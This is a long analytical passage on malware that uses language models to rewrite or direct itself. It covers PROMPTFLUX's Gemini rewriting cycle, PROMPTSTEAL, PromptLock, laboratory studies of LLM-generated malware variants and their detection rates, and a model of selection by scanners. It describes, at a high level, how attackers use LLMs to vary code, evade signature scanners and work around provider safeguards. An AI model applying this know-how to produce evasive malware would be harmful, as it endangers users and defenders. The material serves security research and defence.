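The security company HYAS demonstrated part of this idea in 2023 with BlackMamba, a program that recorded keystrokes. Each time it ran, it fetched its recording code from an OpenAI model, so that part could differ between runs while the rest of the program stayed the same. PROMPTFLUX, which Google's researchers identified in early June 2025, was meant to go further by having the model rewrite the malware itself and using the result as the next version.

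### What PROMPTFLUX was meant to do

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX as a dropper written in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. It opened a decoy installer to hide its other activity. Its author also programmed it to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, so unlike most droppers, it could in principle reproduce.

A script suits this kind of rewriting. Zmist had to disassemble machine code before changing it, and Simile had to translate its code into a simpler notation. VBScript is already readable text, and Windows interprets it as it runs, so a language model can return a new version that is ready to run.

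The design amounted to a copying cycle:

1. The script sends a request to Google's Gemini model, using a key (a kind of password for a customer's account) that is stored in the script.
2. Gemini returns new code.
3. The script saves this code in the folder of programs that Windows starts when the user logs in.
4. The new version runs and sends a request of its own.

Google found several variations of PROMPTFLUX. One had a module called "Thinking Robot", which periodically requested new code for evading antivirus software. In another, a function called "Thinging" was supposed to have Gemini rewrite the whole script every hour. Each rewrite had to keep the decoy installer, the key and the rewriting logic, without which the new version could not rewrite itself again.

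### What worked

In the Thinking Robot version, the author had disabled the function that would have replaced the script with Gemini's code. The script still saved Gemini's replies to a log file. The author had also switched off other unfinished features, and the script limited its calls to Gemini.

The hourly version was written to complete the cycle, but Google described only the instructions for it, not any copies it had produced, so it is unclear whether a rewritten script ever ran, let alone requested a working successor. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

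Some of the publicity was less careful and made PROMPTFLUX's planned abilities sound like working ones. The summary of Google's own report named PROMPTFLUX as an example of malware that disguises its own code while running, just after saying that attackers were using such malware in active operations. Google (2025) announced that AI-powered malware could change its code "on the fly", and SiliconANGLE then ran the headline *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025).

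The only series of PROMPTFLUX versions that anyone is known to have observed was probably its author's own work. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*, Google's team discovered PROMPTFLUX while searching VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners, for code that contacted Gemini. The team then saw the author upload updated versions, probably to test how well they evaded detection. Storm's operators may have done the same kind of testing, but not where researchers could see it.

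### The sceptics

Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told Assured Intelligence (2025) that Google's discoveries were "pretty minor". He cited a LinkedIn post, since partly redacted, by Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. Hutchins pointed out that PROMPTFLUX contained no method of evading antivirus software and left the problem to Gemini. Gee added that Gemini can't supply one either, so the malware "doesn't work".

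That conclusion is too strong for simple signature scanners. The Mutation Engine contained no information about particular scanners either, yet its output evaded search strings. A model that only rephrased a script could have a similar effect. The objection is stronger against the idea that PROMPTFLUX would get better at hiding. In the design Google described, Gemini received no information about which earlier versions scanners had caught, so it could not learn from those detections.

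*AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) reports a broader argument that Hutchins made in an April 2026 interview with the security company Expel. He said antivirus makers had already countered polymorphic malware by monitoring behaviour, so it hardly matters how often a program rewrites its code. He added that attackers could buy conventional rewriting tools that work "very, very well", and he saw no reason for them to adopt a worse tool just because it used AI.

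Hutchins had also tried using language models to write malware. He found that when someone with moderate skill used them, they tended to produce the most common techniques, which defenders also detect most often. If Gemini did the same, its rewrites might have removed one signature but introduced features that scanners already detected. Hutchins gave no figures, though, and models have improved quickly, so his results may not hold for newer ones.

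He exaggerated when he said that the industry "got rid of" antivirus software based on static signatures. Security products still examine a file's contents before it runs and its behaviour afterwards. Malware can therefore still get past one layer of defence by changing its form, though usually not past all of them.

### What a rewritten copy would have inherited

If the hourly version had worked, each script would have been based on the one before it and would probably have resembled it. The degree of resemblance would depend on how much of the code a model changes when it rewrites it, which researchers have measured in the laboratory. Google described nothing like Simile's simplifying step, which removed the previous version's disguise before adding a new one, so an unusual feature that hid one version might have passed to the next.

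Frequent rewriting would have worked against this. If a feature has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has about an 8% chance of surviving a day's 24 rewrites. A form that a scanner missed would probably be gone before the script reached another machine.

If PROMPTFLUX had only rewritten itself, each version on a computer would have replaced its predecessor and left a single successor, so no population would have formed. For some versions to leave more descendants than others, PROMPTFLUX would also have had to copy itself to other drives and folders.

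The script would also have had to keep working after each rewrite. The Mutation Engine followed fixed rules that nearly always produced working decryptors, whereas a language model can make a new mistake in any rewrite. Even if 99% of hourly rewrites worked, only about 79% of machines would still have a working script after a day, and about 18% after a week.

If Gemini had mistakenly left out the rewriting logic and kept everything else, the script would still have worked but would never have changed again. Some of Sperl's programs lost their ability to mutate in much the same way.

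All this is hypothetical, because there is no sign that PROMPTFLUX ever spread. Its intended protection is also closer to engineered than selected. Although Gemini would have written each disguise, it would have done so at the author's request, before any scanner had removed the copies without it.

### PROMPTSTEAL and PromptLock

PROMPTSTEAL, the malware in Google's report that queried a language model during real attacks, did not rewrite its own code. In June 2025 Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using it against Ukraine. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported the same malware as LAMEHUG. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

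PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it used the hosting company Hugging Face to send requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. The model returned Windows commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

This arrangement keeps the commands out of the file, so a scanner cannot find them there. The model might also word them differently on different machines. But the commands never become part of the program, so a later copy does not inherit them. Newer samples of PROMPTSTEAL had more obfuscation and communicated differently with the attackers. Google attributed these changes to continued development, which means that people made them.

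PromptLock was ransomware that used a language model in a similar way, to write short scripts that searched, stole and encrypted files on Windows and Linux. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that researchers at the university had built it as a proof of concept and that the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. A sample's code may show what it can do without showing whether anyone intended to use it. Months later, @IT's *「AI駆動ランサムウェア」出現、高度な偽情報も急増* (2026), an article on ESET's findings, still presented PromptLock as ransomware that ESET had discovered.

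### Samples reported in 2026

HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, sends Gemini a fixed request and gets back code that downloads and runs other malware. It compiles this code in memory, without writing it to disk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) notes that, unlike PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE does not use the model to update itself. Google saw small changes across many samples, all submitted by a single VirusTotal user. It suspected that they came from one developer or a small group, probably still testing a proof of concept.

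Google Threat Intelligence Group's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), probably swaps the two programs' names in a sentence that attributes self-modification through VBScript to HONESTCUE. The wording closely follows Google's earlier description of PROMPTFLUX, and HONESTCUE receives code in C#, not VBScript. A table in the same report lists four malware families with disguises that involve a language model, and it describes only PROMPTFLUX as modifying itself dynamically.

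Two of the others, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, came from attackers linked to Russia who targeted Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless code, apparently written by a model, that makes the malicious part harder to notice. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving status 32 times. This decoy code has the same purpose as the padding in Simile, but the model supplied it before the attackers released the malware, so neither program needs a model to stay hidden.

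News coverage again claimed more than Google had. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* said the May report described malware with a mutation engine that rewrites parts of the code whenever it infects a new system. That description fits many polymorphic and metamorphic viruses, but Google called the use of language models for such purposes "often experimental".

PROMPTSPY, an Android program that ESET discovered, uses a model to protect itself without changing its code. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. It can use these to pin itself in the list of recent apps, which helps it keep running. It also places an invisible layer over the uninstall button, without using the model. ESET recorded only one detection after the discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data,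 running malware* (2026).

In May 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, said that similar malware was circulating but was "mostly experimental". He expected attackers to adopt the approach once they found something that worked at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026).

By September, security researchers at Cisco Talos had found CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that queries four commercial models. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes how each model votes for the next action, such as stealing data or ensuring the malware survives a restart. The models can choose only from a fixed list of actions. Talos worked out the voting procedure by reading the code. It never saw the program run against a real target, because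 the copy it examined had placeholders instead of keys.

Some malware contains text intended to stop AI-based tools from analysing it. Talos also traced one such technique to an instructor who taught simulated attacks, and found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. Attackers had evidently copied this protective trait from one another. It did not spread through malware copying itself, and Talos did not show that detection had removed samples without it.

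| Malware | What the model supplies while it runs | Does it rewrite its own code? | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A new version of the script | Designed to, not shown to have succeeded | In development or testing |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Windows commands | No | Attacks on Ukraine |
| PromptLock | Scripts to steal and encrypt files | No | University proof of concept |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and run other malware | No | Probably a proof of concept |
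| PROMPTSPY | Taps and other gestures | No | One detection after its discovery |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | A choice from a fixed menu | No | Copy with placeholder keys |

The later reports are mostly about AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. In November 2026 Google described a framework that compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the framework found and exploited the flaws without human involvement. Hutchins had said in April that end-to-end attacks still needed human direction, so that part of his argument may already be out of date. The framework wrote new attacks but was not reported to rewrite itself.

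ESET found some self-modifying "skills" (add-ons that tell an AI agent how to perform a task) in a collection of nearly 900,000. Self-modification is not necessarily malicious, and there is no indication that these skills spread or changed to avoid detection. As of November 2026, none of these accounts from Google, ESET or Talos describes malware that used a language model to rewrite itself in live attacks. But the companies can report only what they find, and they may not recognise rewritten copies as versions of the same program.

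### How much AI-enabled malware reached users

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how often such malware reached real users. The team collected 405 samples and searched customer records for them. It found 12 (3%) on devices running the company's protection software. The software raised alerts for all 12, and none required a new method of detection.

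Many of the other samples were demonstrations. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could withdraw the money. Other programs kept detailed logs that a real attacker would have switched off, and PROMPTFLUX's log of Gemini's replies may be another example. Companies had also uploaded known samples to test their defences. The number of samples in public collections is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks.

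Unit 42 also used broad criteria for the study and included malware that had AI only in its branding, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. The 3% is a share of this mixed collection and does not indicate how common AI-enabled malware is on users' machines.

Most of the 12 samples belonged to FunkSec, a ransomware family. Analysts believe a language model wrote part of its code. Unit 42 mentions seven FunkSec variants in its text but includes eight in its list of files, and the total of 12 requires eight. The other four samples had a looser connection with AI. One was a malicious recipe app, and another was included because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed lures.

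Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as querying a model while running. Its finding that existing methods were sufficient therefore applies to malware that a model helped write or whose delivery had some link to AI, and is little evidence about a working PROMPTFLUX. Unit 42 also concludes that AI changes how malware is written and not how it executes. That may be true of FunkSec, but PROMPTSTEAL cannot steal anything until a model supplies the commands.

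Another limitation is that the study's records from customers' devices cover only December 2024 to June 2025, although it appeared in August 2026. The records end in the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and first saw PROMPTSTEAL in use, before it found HONESTCUE. They all come from customers of one security company, which has a commercial interest in showing that its products work. People without such protection may have had different experiences.

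Unit 42's search method was particularly unsuitable for malware that rewrites itself, because it identified each sample by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. If PROMPTFLUX had rewritten itself every hour on a customer's computer, each version would have had a new hash, and a search for the original hash would have missed them all. Searching by hash has the same problem with ordinary polymorphic malware.

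Unit 42 took FunkSec's seven builds in six days as a sign that its author was using a language model. This is weak evidence, because a programmer can compile several versions in an afternoon. Storm's server issued new files much faster, long before such models existed.

### Dependence on the model's provider

Storm's operators controlled the servers that changed their malware, but PROMPTFLUX relied on a language model run by Google, which had good reason to stop it and disabled the assets linked to it. Once a provider revokes the key in a script like this, copies that rely on that key can't obtain new versions. They keep their current form, as Storm's remaining copies did after its servers disappeared.

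A provider can also change how the model responds. Google said it had used what it learned from PROMPTFLUX to help Gemini refuse such requests. The script's author had set it to use the current release of a Gemini model so that it would keep working when Google retired an old one, but this would also have exposed it to any new safeguards. No earlier virus in this history relied on a mutation engine that defenders could change after the virus was released.

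Defenders can also look for signs that malware is contacting a model, however much the rest of its code changes. Google found PROMPTFLUX this way, and Talos searches for similar traces, including the addresses of model providers and the text of requests. Like Flibi's translator, the request is a part that the malware cannot do without. Such a request does not prove malice, because many legitimate programs contact the same providers.

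Safeguards and cost may have discouraged attackers as much as detection did. In InfoCom's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ενισχύει τις δυνατότητες των κυβερνοεγκληματιών* (2026), Jiří Kropáč of ESET said that language models' built-in protections were probably slowing the adoption of malware like PROMPTSPY. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google named the price of computing power and access to the best models as one of the main barriers.

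Hourly rewriting would be expensive on a large scale. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. Suppose each rewrite used 20,000 tokens, counting both the old script and the new one. A botnet of 10,000 machines would use 4.8 billion tokens a day. Google found criminals reselling stolen access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, which would put the daily bill between $480 and $120,000. The botnet would also send 240,000 requests a day, which a provider would almost certainly notice. A conventional mutation engine produces new copies for almost no money and without contacting an outside service.

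Attackers have tried to make their access to language models harder to cut off. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen credentials. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new keys, but only through a control server that defenders can look for and block. CLOSEDQUORUM can keep operating if one of its four model services becomes unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). All three programs still depend on outside companies. In one case Google described in November, a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked.

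Models that anyone can download are a more serious problem for this defence. PromptLock ran an OpenAI model through Ollama, a program that lets people use models on their own hardware, so no provider could have revoked its access. Billy Leonard of Google told Axios that his team was also concerned that attackers might weaken the safeguards in downloaded models.

Language models are too large for a virus to carry unnoticed. The one that PROMPTSTEAL used has about 32 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. At two bytes each, they take up about 64 gigabytes, whereas the Mutation Engine took up about two kilobytes. Smaller and compressed models exist, but even these are far too large. An attacker could run the model on a server instead, but defenders could then try to find and shut down that server, as they could with Storm's.

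QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and other credentials, used AI tools already installed on infected machines to search for more secrets. Google observed it in real operations. If an AI tool like this connects to an outside model through the victim's account, the provider may have to suspend that account to stop the malware.

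## Laboratory measurements of language models as rewriting engines

Nobody has shown PROMPTFLUX producing a working successor, but several research groups have had language models write or rewrite malware in the laboratory. Most of their results show that a model can produce many different versions of a program, not that malware evolves to escape scanners. Researchers usually repair or discard the versions that don't work, which selects for working code. Only a few experiments have also used a detector's results to choose which versions to keep.

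### How much the versions differed

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write the same test program 200 times. The program had one module to find certain files, one to encrypt them, one to send them to a server, and a fourth to run the other three in order. In 100 runs, the model received only a description of the task. In the other 100, it also received summaries of earlier versions and an instruction to differ from them. The model also wrote tests for the first three modules, and a fixed script tested the finished program. If a test failed, the model received the error and tried again. Everything ran in an isolated environment with dummy files.

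The researchers compared the versions by structural distance, which treats a program as a tree where each operation branches into the parts it acts on. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes one must add, delete or relabel to turn one into the other, divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree. The sum 7 + 5, from the slips of paper in the first section, has three nodes: the plus sign and the two numbers. Changing it to 7 + 5 − 0 adds two more, so the distance is 2/5, or 0.4.

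| Module | Mean distance, plain task | Mean distance, told to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Encrypting files | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sending files | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Running the other three | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The instruction made little difference to the first three modules, which varied considerably without it. It had a large effect only on the last module, which the model otherwise wrote from nearly the same template every time.

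This kind of diversity also occurs outside malware. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which examines the security of C++ code, cites research by Ouyang and colleagues in which ChatGPT gave noticeably different programs for the same request. The diversity can therefore be explained without reference to a detector.

The 200 programs also lacked the inheritance that selection requires. In the plain runs, the model started from the same description each time, so there was no reason to expect a version to resemble the one before it more than any other. In the remaining runs, earlier versions influenced later ones only as examples to avoid.

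### Signatures that still matched

Analysts often group similar samples so they can treat them as one family. Hortea and colleagues applied a standard grouping method to the versions the model wrote when instructed to make them different. For three of the modules, the method left between 88% and 93% of these versions ungrouped, but for the module that sent files, it left only 2% ungrouped.

Much of that contrast comes from the method. For each module, the researchers chose the distance threshold that gave the clearest groups. Two versions counted as neighbours at a distance of up to 0.125 for the file-finding module and up to 0.35 for the file-sending module. The instruction to differ explains little of the file-finding result, because 91% of that module's versions were ungrouped even without it.

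Ordinary signatures did much better. The researchers searched for sequences of up to ten words or symbols that many versions shared. For the last two modules, a single sequence matched all 100 versions in each set of runs. Every finished program contained those modules, so one signature was enough to detect all the programs. Matching every version of the first two modules took up to three signatures at the longest length tested.

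The shared sequences came from the fixed interfaces between modules, such as the names by which one module called another. Hortea and colleagues describe the model's polymorphism as "wide but shallow" because it changed the inside of each module but not these interfaces. Their instructions specified the interfaces, although they attribute the pattern to the model. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a model would keep constant without such instructions.

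The researchers also chose the signatures after seeing every version. An analyst with only the first sample would have had to guess which parts would recur, although the interfaces would have been a reasonable guess. To limit false alarms, the researchers excluded sequences made up entirely of standard programming language elements, but they did not report testing the signatures on harmless programs.

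The tests did not cover behaviour-based detection, which would probably have treated the 200 programs much alike, since all of them found, encrypted and sent files.

### Cost and smaller models

Hortea and colleagues put the cost of a validated program at $0.41 for the plain task and $0.73 when the model was also told to make the program different. These figures assume a discount for text that the model receives repeatedly, and at list prices they would be $0.44 and $1.16. Both estimates also appear to omit the cost of writing tests, since the cost table covers all 866 requests to write code but none of the 670 requests to write tests. Even at $0.73 each, 10,000 different copies would cost $7,300.

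The model also made more mistakes when its output had to differ from earlier versions. It needed no retries in 63 of those runs, compared with 79 of the 100 plain runs.

A small model that ran on the attacker's or victim's machine would avoid these fees. Hortea and colleagues tested seven such models, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on the file-finding module alone. The five smallest never produced a working version, and the second largest succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. The largest succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%.

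Versions written by the largest of the small models had a mean structural distance of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for Claude's versions of the same module. The researchers attributed the higher figure to broken code, including stray text and calls to nonexistent functions. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the 126 versions as functional. But they are right that a high distance does not show that a mutation engine is good, because a program full of random errors would also score highly.

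### Rewriting existing malware

Hortea's programs came from a description, but other researchers have had models rewrite existing malware. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, describes an early example from 2024, in which Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make 100 variants of each of four malicious programs. Of the 400 variants, 211 compiled into working programs. According to the survey, the variants were partially effective at evading antivirus software.

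In *LLMalMorph*, Akil, Li and colleagues (2025) used Codestral, a model with 22 billion parameters, to rewrite the source code of ten Windows malware programs. The model rewrote one function (a self-contained piece of code) at a time, following one of six general instructions. After each change, the researchers compiled the program and corrected any errors by hand. They produced 618 variants with 13.67 hours of manual work, a little over a minute per variant.

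Codestral ran on a single graphics card. Hortea and colleagues concluded that attackers still need a leading commercial model, but they tested nothing between a 1.5-billion-parameter model and Claude. Their conclusion looks too strong for attackers willing to fix some errors themselves.

Akil and colleagues checked the variants with VirusTotal, and 449 of the 618 (72.7%) had a lower detection rate than the original program. For the shortest program, the average share of scanners that flagged it fell from 72.0% to 40.7%. The share fell by 10 to 16 percentage points for four others, but by less than two points for the Conti and Babuk ransomware. For most of the programs, at least half of the scanners, on average, still flagged the variants.

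Some of the less-detected variants had also stopped working properly, and a scanner that ignores ransomware that can no longer encrypt files, for example, is not necessarily wrong. The researchers compared each of these variants' requests to Windows with the original's. For four programs, at least 66% of the less-detected variants preserved the original's function. For the other six, the share ranged from about 20% to 56%. If each program had contributed equally to the 449 less-detected variants, about half of the 449, or 38% of all 618 variants, would have been both less detected and functional.

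The highest figure in the paper, a 91% success rate against a machine-learning detector, applies to only one program under one of the six instructions. The detector had recognised only four of the ten original programs, so the researchers could test only variants of those four. In 15 of the 24 combinations of program and instruction, no variant escaped detection. Two other detectors had recognised none of the originals, so they could not be used for the comparison.

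Each variant kept the functions that the model had already rewritten, so changes accumulated. But the researchers continued from every variant, whether or not scanners detected it. Detection rates did not fall steadily as the model rewrote more functions, and sometimes they rose. We would expect this if changes accumulated without selection for evading detection.

### Repeated rewriting without selection

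Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested how harmless programs change under repeated rewriting of the kind planned for PROMPTFLUX. They had language models change short programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so neither performance nor a detector influenced which version came next. At PROMPTFLUX's intended rate of one rewrite an hour, 300 changes would take 12.5 days.

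The models kept producing the same few structures. In 87% of the 150 chains in the main experiment, the program took fewer than 20 structural forms, so more than 93% of changes in those chains repeated an earlier form. Conventional random mutation produced about 143 forms in the same number of steps. If rewritten malware behaved this way, signatures for a few recurring forms might cover most of its versions.

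However, the results varied widely between models. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 contained only six different programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301. The wording of the request also affected the results in ways that were hard to predict. The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, so longer programs in ordinary languages may not converge as strongly.

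A version in one of these chains often has the same structure as its parent, but this may not be evidence of heredity. If a model drew every chain towards the same few forms, the version would resemble unrelated ones just as closely. Simile's simplifying step made versions more alike in much the same way. Gurkan and colleagues counted repetition within each chain, which does not measure how similar different chains became.

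In an experiment called Digital Red Queen, language models modified programs that competed with one another. The programs became more alike in behaviour but not in code. If malware did the same, it could become easier for a behavioural detector to recognise, even while its code remained varied.

### Letting a detector choose

Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, from December 2024, describes a test in which a language model repeatedly rewrote malicious JavaScript. The test used a detector's verdict to choose which version to keep and a behaviour check to discard versions that no longer did the same thing. Each round started from the previous round's best version, so a change that helped a script evade detection could persist. This meets the conditions for selection much better than producing hundreds of variants does. But the scripts did not reproduce by themselves, and Unit 42 set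 up the whole process, so it was closer to breeding than to natural selection.

| Study | Did it measure diversity? | Did it select for working code? | Did a detector choose which versions to keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hortea and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by testing and repair | No |
| Akil and colleagues | No | Partly, since variants had to compile | No, scanners only scored the results |
| Gurkan and colleagues | Yes | Only for valid code | No |
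| Unit 42 | No | Yes | Yes |

Malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them by hand until no scanner raises an alarm, according to a finding cited in *Trident* (2026). A language model can automate the revisions. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025), a model searched for changes that would get malicious apps past three machine-learning detectors, and needed about three attempts on average for each success.

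Such a search can also fail. Rullo (2026) points out in *Phantomware* that only some changes preserve what a program does, and a detector may recognise every version that still works. Even if an undetected version exists, no fixed number of attempts guarantees that a search will find it. A low average number of attempts in that experiment therefore need not hold for other detectors.

### Retraining the detector

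Unit 42 then used rewriting to improve its own detector. It had a language model create 10,000 new versions of phishing scripts from 2021 or earlier and added them to the detector's training data. The retrained detector's detection rate on real scripts from 2022 and later was 10% higher. Unit 42 does not say whether this means ten percentage points or a tenth more detections, and it gives no figure for false alarms. Unit 42 is part of a company that sells the detector.

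Testing on later, real malware was a strength of this experiment. According to Rullo, the few existing evaluations of such retraining had used the same kinds of attack for training and testing, so they could not show whether the protection extended to new attacks. The extra training helped with ordinary phishing scripts, but Unit 42 did not report running its search again on the retrained detector, so we don't know how well the training protected against the method that had produced the training data.

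Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* that retraining a detector once often fails against attackers who adapt to the new version. When they repeatedly updated the detector in response to new attacks, the average number of queries an attacker needed for each success rose by up to about a hundredfold. If each query required a new program at Hortea's lower price of $0.41, an increase from 10 queries to 1,000 would raise the cost of one success from $4.10 to $410. Their attacker learned by trial and error which changes worked, without using a language model, and the tests covered only three malware families.

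Rullo similarly argues that this kind of training protects only against the patterns in the training examples, and cites work by Zainab and colleagues that found uneven protection across attacks. Defenders also have few samples to rewrite when a new family appears. Rullo trained a detector on many other families but gave it just five samples of the family under test. Across 57 families, it missed 10.5% of the newest samples, although it caught all of them in 34 families. Rullo proposes skipping the rewriting and generating only the numerical descriptions that a detector would derive from new variants. This avoids creating working malware, and training on the descriptions improved detection in Rullo's tests.

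Nearly all of this work concerns detectors that examine code without running it. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports four generations of a contest between adaptive malware and a detector that monitored behaviour.

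## When detection selects among variants: the cases compared

Detection can select among variants only if copies differ, scanners remove some forms more often than others, and the surviving copies pass on their form. The table compares the cases on these three conditions and shows whether any protection appeared that nobody had written.

| Case | What varied | Did copies inherit their parent's form? | What removed copies or chose among them | Did protection appear that nobody wrote? |
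|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation Engine | The decryptor | No | Scanners | No |
| Macro viruses | The macros, often by accident | Yes | Scanners, users and fatal copying errors | Some variants escaped scanners, but nobody showed that they outspread their parents |
| Zmist and Simile | The whole body | Very little, apart from the odds in Simile's "genes" | Scanners, though both viruses were rare | No |
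| Storm | The encryption key, the decryptor and sometimes the program | No, the server supplied it | The operators | None known |
| Zellome | The decryptor | No | A search inside the worm | No |
| Self-copying programs of 2010 and 2011 | The whole program | Yes | Fatal mutations and the author's guard programs | Possibly once, in 2011 |
| PROMPTFLUX | The whole script, by design | Probably in part, if it had worked | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | No |
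| Language models in the laboratory | The source code | Only where a version started from an earlier one | Tests, repairs and, in one study, a detector | No, the models wrote it on request |

Macro viruses and Sperl's self-copying programs come closest to meeting every condition. Most of the other cases fail the inheritance condition, because an engine or a server gave each copy a new form that depended little or not at all on its parent's.

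### Whether changes of form can matter

At a 2008 Virus Bulletin conference, Iliopoulos and colleagues gave a different reason why malware had not evolved. Polymorphic and metamorphic viruses change only their form, so in their view every copy reproduces equally well and "differential fitness will never be realized". A behavioural rule can therefore wipe out the whole population, except for any copies that behave differently.

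Detectors that ignore form do not select among forms. If a behavioural rule removes half the copies of every form, each form makes up the same share of the survivors as it did of the original population.

A signature scanner, by contrast, can remove one copy and miss another that does the same thing. The corrupted copy of CIH, one of Iliopoulos and colleagues' own examples, shows this.

Smith makes a similar argument by comparing the changes that mutation engines produce with silent mutations, which alter an organism's DNA but not the protein it codes for. The comparison works for behavioural detection, but signature scanning is more like reading the DNA itself, where silent mutations are visible. Influenza viruses might be a better comparison, because they escape antibodies when their surface proteins change but go on infecting cells in much the same way.

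Iliopoulos and colleagues had a stronger case when they wrote that changes of form cannot lead to new functions, which is true by definition. This matters for whether malware could develop a new way to spread, but protection from scanners doesn't always require a new function.

Changing behaviour does not guarantee that malware will escape detection either. Iliopoulos and colleagues expected selection to favour malware that behaved like legitimate software, because antivirus makers are reluctant to risk false alarms. A virus could become less conspicuous by losing its payload, but it would still have to copy itself, which a detector can look for. Iliopoulos and colleagues acknowledged that evolving malware might have shared features by which defenders could recognise it, though nobody knew what these would be.

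Their timescale also looks optimistic. They thought malware could match the 31,500 generations of the *E. coli* experiment within weeks, which requires about one generation a minute for 22 days. A program that copies itself within one machine might reach that rate, but spreading to another machine often depends on someone opening a file. At one generation a day, 31,500 generations would take 86 years.

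### A calculation with and without inheritance

Suppose a signature scanner misses 10% of the forms that a virus can take. In each generation it removes half the copies with recognisable forms, and the survivors then reproduce. Of 1,000 copies, 100 have a missed form and 900 a recognisable one. The scanner leaves 100 and 450, so missed forms now make up 18.2% of the population. What happens in later generations depends on inheritance:

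| Generation | Every copy draws a new form | Half keep the parent's form and half draw a new one | Every copy keeps the parent's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 14.1% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 17.4% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 19.8% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 10% | 21.5% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 22.7% | 78.0% |
| Long run | 10% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

If *x* is the missed share before a scan, the share afterwards is 2*x*/(1 + *x*). If a fraction *k* of copies keep their parent's form, the missed share in the next generation starts at *k* × 2*x*/(1 + *x*) + (1 − *k*) × 0.1. When *k* is one half, the share settles at 25% before each scan. A scan raises it to 40%. Offspring that keep their parent's form then contribute 20 percentage points and those that draw a new one contribute 5, which returns the share to 25%.

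When a virus draws a new form for every copy, a more thorough scanner does not change the share of offspring whose forms it misses. Even if the scanner removed every copy it recognised, so that all the survivors had missed forms, only 10% of their offspring would have one. If half the copies inherited their parent's form, that share would be 55%.

The Mutation Engine's decryptors fit the column in which every copy gets a new form, and Simile's body is probably close to it. Macro viruses and slow viruses belong nearer the other end, where copies keep their parent's form.

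The calculation is closely related to the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, which animal and plant breeders use to predict the effect of selection. The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of their whole generation. The heritability, *h*², is the fraction of that difference that reappears in the offspring, and *R* is the resulting change from one generation to the next.

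In the example, the first scan raises the missed share by 8.2 points, so *S* is 8.2. *R* is zero if no copies inherit their parent's form, 4.1 points if half do, and 8.2 points if all do. These values match the first generation in the table.

With partial inheritance, the simple equation overestimates later gains, because copies that draw a new form pull the population back towards 10%. The share settles at 25% because, at that level, each scan raises it by 15 points, of which inheritance preserves 7.5, and the newly drawn forms lower it by 7.5.

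New signatures can undo much of the gain. Suppose that after five generations the scanner's makers add signatures for 90% of the forms it had been missing, so that it now misses 1% of all forms. If the copies are spread evenly over the forms it had been missing, the share of copies it misses in the population with full inheritance falls from 78% to 7.8%, then rises to about 73% after five more generations. In the population without inheritance, that share falls to 1% and stays there.

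If the new signatures cover every missed form, the population with full inheritance cannot recover until an accident or an author produces another form. The makers are also likely to receive samples of a form that selection has multiplied among the first. Inheritance helps a population build up protection, but without new variation it also makes the population an easy target, much like Sperl's programs that had stopped mutating.

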